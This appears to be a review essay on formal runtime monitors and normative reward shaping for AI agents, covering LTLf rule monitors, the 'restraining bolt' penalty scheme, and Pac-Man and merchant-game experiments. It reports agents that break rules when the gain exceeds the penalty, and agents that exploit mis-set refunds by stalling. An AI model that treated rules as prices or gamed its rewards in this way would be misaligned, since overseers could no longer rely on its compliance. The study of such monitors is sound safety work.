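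In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it acts, and a program verifies the plan against the rules. If a monitor later blocks a call, the plan shows the agent another way to complete the task. On 207 tasks, the agents broke no rule and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative. The completion result is more informative than the perfect compliance, because the monitor blocks every call that would break one of the formal rules.

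In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use LTLf and keep a separate automaton for each rule, so that a report can identify the broken rule. When a call would break a rule, the software blocks it, replaces it with a safe alternative or asks a human. It also deletes the rejected call from the recorded run, so a duty that applies only after a forbidden call never comes into force. The software cannot block an omission, so if a rule requires a confirmation after every refund, it reminds the agent at the end of the session and marks the rule as broken if the confirmation is still missing.

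Their rules can also contain an assumption about the environment, such as "the policy service supplies valid authorisations". The agent satisfies the rule if it meets its own obligation or if the assumption is false. This fairly excuses the agent when the assumption fails. But once the assumption has failed permanently, every way of behaving satisfies the rule, so the formula again gives no reason to prefer one to another.

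Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs of the model Claude 3.7 in three areas of customer service and checked them against 37 rules. The results show how much information a single verdict can leave out. Judged by outcome alone, the model succeeded in all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of the tasks in each area. When they also required that no attempt break any rule, the figure fell to 0% in all three areas. The main reason was a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the model broke in almost every successful run. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59%, 26% and 19%.

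Permissions usually enter these systems as conditions of a prohibition, like the officer's wave in the traffic code. In Anand and colleagues' example, a company allows business-class flights only when there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. The rule becomes "if the class is business, then business class is allowed", and software determines from the earlier steps whether it is allowed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same pattern for destructive actions, requiring that somebody approved each deletion before the agent makes it. The approval must be for the same object, which plain LTL cannot require when the number of objects is unlimited, as with the files in the Privacy Act. The study therefore uses a richer temporal logic with variables, and Anand and colleagues track each travel route separately while the agent runs.

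*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps permissions, prohibitions and obligations as separate kinds of rule and ranks them by priority. In one example, a company bans the export of regulated data, but a higher-ranked permission lets an agent export it with a credential from the compliance office. In another, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security, and the system alerts somebody if the agent misses the deadline. The system also forbids everything that no rule permits, so a robot could not sound its chime at midnight unless a rule allowed it. Joshi and colleagues have built a prototype and demonstrate it on examples, but they do not report how well agents complete tasks under it.

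## Does penalising each violation separately solve the problem?

A norm written as a single formula stops guiding a learning agent once the agent has broken it. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues proposed a device that keeps guiding it, the normative restraining bolt. It is a list of norms, each with a violation specification in LTLf and a penalty. During training, software runs one automaton per formula alongside the environment. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward R(s, a) minus the penalty rᵢ for each norm i that it breaks at that step:

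R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ

An agent that breaks no norm pays nothing and earns nothing extra, so the merchant no longer gains compliance rewards by stalling.

### Resetting after a breach

The violation specification for the red-light rule, F(red ∧ crossing), stays true after the first breach, so the robot would be penalised at every later step whatever it did. Neufeld and colleagues therefore move the automaton back after each breach, so that a robot that crosses at red three times is penalised three times. For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the duty may still be in force.

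LTLf could detect each violation of a punctual obligation without a reset. Let "last" be true only in the final state of the run so far. The formula F(red ∧ crossing ∧ last) is true exactly when the robot is breaking the rule now, and the engineer can test it at every step.

For duties with deadlines, the reset rules determine what counts as one breach, and they can give odd results. For example, suppose a robot must keep the parcel box locked from loading until it reaches the door, and the condition "loading" is true only at s0. If the robot locks the box at s0 and opens it at s1 and s2, it is penalised twice. If it leaves the depot with the box already open and never closes it, it is penalised only once, because the breach at s0 returns the automaton to its starting state, where the duty is not yet in force, and loading does not happen again. The engineer can avoid this by using a condition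 that stays true, such as "parcel on board".

An achievement obligation ends at its deadline. A robot that fails to deliver a parcel by six o'clock is penalised and the automaton resets, so delivering at seven brings the same penalty as never delivering. If the customer is still owed the parcel, the engineer has to add a second norm that requires delivery after the deadline.

### The merchant pays

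Neufeld and colleagues tested the technique on the merchant game. They also let the formulas refer to the merchant's actions as well as the facts in each state, so a merchant who walks past a tree no longer violates a ban on felling trees.

Under the pacifist norms, entering a dangerous area costs 5 points and failing to hand over the goods to the bandits costs another 120. If the merchant spends one step in each area it enters, the total penalties are as follows, ignoring the discount for later points:

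| Route | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| enter one area and hand over the goods | 5 |
| enter both areas and hand over the goods in each | 10 |
| enter one area and fight | 125 |
| enter both areas and fight in each | 250 |

Neither the full-compliance formula nor the weak-compliance formula could distinguish between the first two routes. With separate penalties, the trained merchant took the first route, as intended. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the resets it would not have avoided the second area, because it would have received the same penalty either way.

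In this test the game forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so the test doesn't show that penalties alone would have made it leave home.

The wood-cutting norms forbid felling trees, with a penalty of 100, but permit the merchant to fell one if it has no wood on board. Neufeld and colleagues model the permission as an exception specification, F(fell ∧ tree ∧ ¬wood on board), with a reward of 100. The reward cancels the penalty in the same step when the merchant fells its first tree, but a second tree brings only the penalty. The trained merchant felled one tree. In a third test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset or lose 50 points, and it took a shorter and less profitable route.

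The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. The next year, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treated each norm as a separate objective and proved what a learner achieves. They count the violations of each norm, with a violation n steps ahead counting as γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. A policy is maximally compliant if, from every state, its expected count is the lowest possible for every norm at once. Such a policy exists if, in every state, some action is best for all the norms. The lowest possible count may be above zero, because the game may force even a maximally compliant merchant through a dangerous area. Under the same condition, a policy that breaks no norm exists exactly when the lowest count is zero for every norm. If norms conflict, the designer ranks them, and a policy always exists that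 is best for the first norm, then best for the second among the policies that remain, and so on.

The discount weakens the first result. With γ = 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while three violations at steps 10, 11 and 12 count as 0.94 in total. A policy that minimises the discounted count may therefore break a norm three times later on to avoid breaking it once now.

The 2025 paper also replaces trial and error with an algorithm that computes the smallest sufficient penalties. These are 2.9 and 67.7 for the pacifist norms, and 88.1 for the ban on felling trees. In a case with conflicting norms, reaching the market before sunset took priority over avoiding dangerous areas. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, 15.5 for missing sunset compared with 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant still entered the unavoidable dangerous area, because the points it earned by trading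 made up the difference. The size of a penalty therefore depends on what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, not on how much the norm matters.

Computing those two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, and the computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of states. But the designer can switch a norm on or off without training the agent again. In one test, the permission to fell a tree took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree standing, felled the second and then obeyed the ban.

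### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses Pac-Man, a game too large for that algorithm. The player moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each food pellet eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point at each step. Two ghosts wander about, and if the player collides with one, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. Two special pellets make the ghosts edible for a while, and eating a ghost then earns 200 points.

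The researchers trained agents with two standard methods. DQN uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. They built six sets of norms from four rules:

- Pac-Man may not eat ghosts.
- It may eat the blue ghost, as an exception to the first rule.
- It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which conflicts with the first rule and ranks above it.
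- It must give up a turn after eating a ghost, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The researchers then tried 100 sets of penalties for each set of norms and kept the best. Each figure below is an average over 20 trained policies that each played 10,000 games. The table shows how the researchers tuned the penalties.

| Norms | Method | Breaches per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
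| none | DQN | 3.71 ghosts eaten | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| no ghosts | DQN | 0.0089 ghosts eaten | 93.1% | 869 |
| no ghosts except blue | DQN | 0.053 orange ghosts eaten | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| no ghosts, but one before 100 points | PPO | 1.03 ghosts eaten, 0.036 deadlines missed | 81.7% | 909 |
| the same, with a pause after eating | PPO | 1.10 ghosts eaten, 0.033 deadlines missed, 0.003 pauses skipped | 90.0% | 1,030 |

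The score falls under the ban almost entirely because the agent loses the points for eating ghosts. The game's maximum of 1,795 points includes 800 for eating four ghosts, so an agent that eats none can score at most 995. Without norms, the agent earned about 742 of its 1,490 points from ghosts and 748 from everything else. Under the ban, it earned about 867 from everything else and won more often.

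With the permission, the DQN agent ate 1.90 blue ghosts a game, slightly more than an agent without norms. The PPO agent broke the ban less often (0.024 times a game), but it ate only 0.73 blue ghosts, against 1.82 without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO found it harder to tell the ghosts apart. Eating fewer blue ghosts violates no norm, since an agent doesn't have to use a permission, but the PPO agent lost much of the freedom the rule was meant to give.

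Where the norms conflict, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost before the deadline. The PPO agent came close to this, but it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost and still missed the deadline. With the same penalties, the DQN agent missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. The agents almost never skipped the required pause with the norms in place, compared with more than three times a game without them.

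The agent also almost never broke the ban on ghosts when it saw only images of the maze, averaging 0.0009 breaches a game. But image-based training did not produce good policies for the sets with conflicting norms, because the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the choices that caused it. Two rival methods, which plan with an abstract model of the game, broke the ban 0.06 and 0.19 times a game in earlier tests. They were competitive when the blue ghost was permitted, with 0.03 and 0.05 breaches a game, but they can handle only maintenance obligations.

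This is the best evidence so far that separate penalties can teach an agent exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. It comes from one small maze with at most three norms at a time, and the game supplies every label correctly. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that had to recognise the relevant facts for itself would sometimes be penalised for breaches it had not committed.

### What the formulas do and what the numbers do

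In the first Pac-Man test, temporal logic adds almost nothing. The violation specification is "eventually Pac-Man eats a ghost", and with the reset this amounts to a fixed penalty each time it eats one, which a programmer could write into the reward without any logic. The rule about eating before 100 points is different because it requires a record of whether Pac-Man has eaten yet, which the automaton keeps. The formulas thus identify breaches and track duties still to be met.

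The formulas do not mark a breach as an offence. The condition of the pausing rule is "Pac-Man eats a ghost", not "Pac-Man eats a ghost in breach of the ban". If the researchers had combined this rule with the permission to eat the blue ghost, Pac-Man would have had to pause even after eating it lawfully. The engineer would have had to write the exception into the pausing rule too, as with the duty to destroy data in the Privacy Act.

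Separate penalties can give three different values to the three runs about killing, which no single formula could. With 5 points for killing and another 120 for killing cruelly, the run without a killing gets a penalty of 0, the gentle killing 5 and the cruel one 125. But 25 gentle killings also total 125, so a planner would choose one cruel killing over 26 gentle ones. Raising the first penalty changes how many gentle killings it takes to outweigh a cruel one, but some number always will.

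Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that a single reward depending only on the current state and action cannot, except in degenerate cases, rank all policies in the same order as several objectives taken in strict priority. This is because a single reward can only add the objectives up with fixed weights. A designer can still choose a reward that ranks one desired policy first, which is what the 2025 algorithm does. But agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, and the reward may rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order.

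A strict order is not always desirable either. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of collision, so under a strict ranking the car stays in the garage, much as the delivery robot returned to its depot when it maximised the probability of a clean record. For Pac-Man they therefore loosened the ranking. They scored each set of penalties by a weighted sum of the agent's share of the maximum game score and its degree of compliance with each norm, where a norm's weight is a number b raised to the power of its rank. With b = 10 and two ranked norms, the weights are 100 and 10 for the norms and 1 for the game score.

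When Pac-Man had to eat early but was permitted to eat only the blue ghost, raising b made it meet the deadline only slightly more often, while it ate far more orange ghosts. No formula determines the right value of b, so the designers have to choose it using their own judgement about how the norms trade off.

### When breaking the norm pays

A penalty deters an agent only if it exceeds what the agent gains from the breach. In the small example with one tree, felling is worth 50 + 100 × 0.9ⁿ points if the market is n steps away. Suppose that felling costs no extra time and that the penalty is 100, as in the wood-cutting test:

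| Steps from tree to market | Value of felling | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 131.0 | +31.0 |
| 4 | 115.6 | +15.6 |
| 6 | 103.1 | +3.1 |
| 8 | 93.0 | −7.0 |
| 12 | 78.2 | −21.8 |

The tree in the example stands six steps from the market, so the merchant fells it, takes the penalty and comes out 3.1 points ahead. It would spare a tree eight steps away. The ban applies at any distance, but in the merchant's reward it works as a tax, and felling a tree near the market is worthwhile despite it. If the price of wood doubled, a tree 12 steps away would bring 106.5 points, and the merchant would fell that one too.

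People sometimes respond to fines in a similar way. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini report a field study of day-care centres that introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. Significantly more parents came late, and the number did not fall after the centres dropped the fine. The comparison is limited, because those parents may have had other reasons to be punctual before the fine, whereas the merchant's only reason to spare the tree is the numerical penalty.

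A penalty far above any possible gain works for a single norm in a predictable game. In Pac-Man, the search for penalties settled on 1,637 points for eating a ghost, which earns 200. With several norms, such a penalty can backfire. When the researchers set the penalty for eating ghosts too high, Pac-Man more often missed the deadline for eating one. A very high penalty for collisions would likewise send the car back to the garage.

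*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty turns a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. Under a constraint, the designer states how much violation is acceptable, and the training process adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that limit. If the penalty never stops growing, the requirement probably cannot be met. The same paper concedes that fixed penalties fit standard training software and are often good enough, and that a hard limit can be sharper than the problem warrants. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead keeps the agent's mission in the reward and states its obligations in a deontic logic, arguing that designing one reward to balance obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls". That approach still relies on numbers, since its logic defines what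 an agent ought to do by what its best-valued actions guarantee.

### Permission as a refund

Adding a formula to a specification never makes more runs lawful, but adding a refund can reduce a run's total penalty. Suppose a robot loses 100 points for crossing at red, and the town then lets robots cross when an officer waves them on. The engineer leaves the old formula alone and adds a refund of 100 points for waved crossings. For the later clause about pedestrians, she adds a penalty of 100 points for crossing at red on a wave while a pedestrian is on the crossing. A robot that does this loses 100 points, gets them back and loses 100 again, for a net penalty of 100, as the code requires.

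Overlapping exceptions to the same ban can cancel its penalty twice. Suppose the town also permits robots with medical supplies to cross at red, and the engineer adds another reward of 100 to offset the penalty. A robot with medical supplies that crosses at red when an officer waves it through then loses 100 and gains 200. To prevent this, the engineer has to combine the two exceptions in one formula or subtract the overlap, so she again needs to know how the clauses interact.

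The refund must also match the penalty. If the penalty is 100 points and the refund only 80, the robot still loses 20 points when it crosses on the officer's wave, so it waits at the light unless crossing is worth more than that. If the refund is 120, the robot gains 20 points each time and may go back and forth for as long as the officer keeps waving. The permission has become an incentive, which again gives the robot a reason to stall. In the 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues compute the penalty for felling trees with their algorithm and then set the refund equal to it by hand.

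A refund cancels an equal penalty only if the agent receives both at the same step. They do fall at the same step for the punctual obligations for which Neufeld and colleagues define exceptions. Suppose, however, that a robot must deliver before a deadline at step 10 unless the customer cancels, and that the penalty for not delivering is 100. The customer cancels at step 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, a refund at the cancellation is worth 72.9 points at the start of the run and the penalty is worth 34.9, so the robot gains 38 points from the cancellation. The engineer can prevent this by writing the exception so that the robot receives the refund at the deadline.

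Even an exact refund can represent only permissions that are exceptions to a ban. Without a ban there is no penalty to cancel, so a refund of zero does nothing and a positive one rewards the robot for doing something merely permitted. Neufeld and colleagues consider only such exceptions, citing the Mīmāṃsā school. That school holds that it is better not to use the permission, but an exact refund gives crossing on a wave and waiting for green the same value, apart from the time the robot saves by crossing. Refunding 99 points of a 100-point penalty would make waiting slightly better. But the points saved would add up, so waiting through a hundred waves and then crossing once without one would score the same as crossing on all hundred waves. Ciabattoni and colleagues rule out such trades by comparing only situations that are otherwise identical.

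A refund also does not protect a permission against later laws. If the town bans robots from the crossing on market days, with a penalty of 100, a robot that is waved across at red on a market day incurs 200 in penalties and gets a refund of 100. The new ban therefore overrides the permission, even if the town did not intend that. In the defeasible logic of Governatori and colleagues, the permission would prevail by default, but here the engineer has to add a second refund for the new ban.

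A right is even less like a refund, because it concerns what its holder could do as well as what the holder does. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal, giving the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that a single reward based on the current state and action typically cannot express such tasks. A right to use the lift has the same form, since whether the robot has it depends on whether it could have taken the lift, even on days when it takes the ramp.
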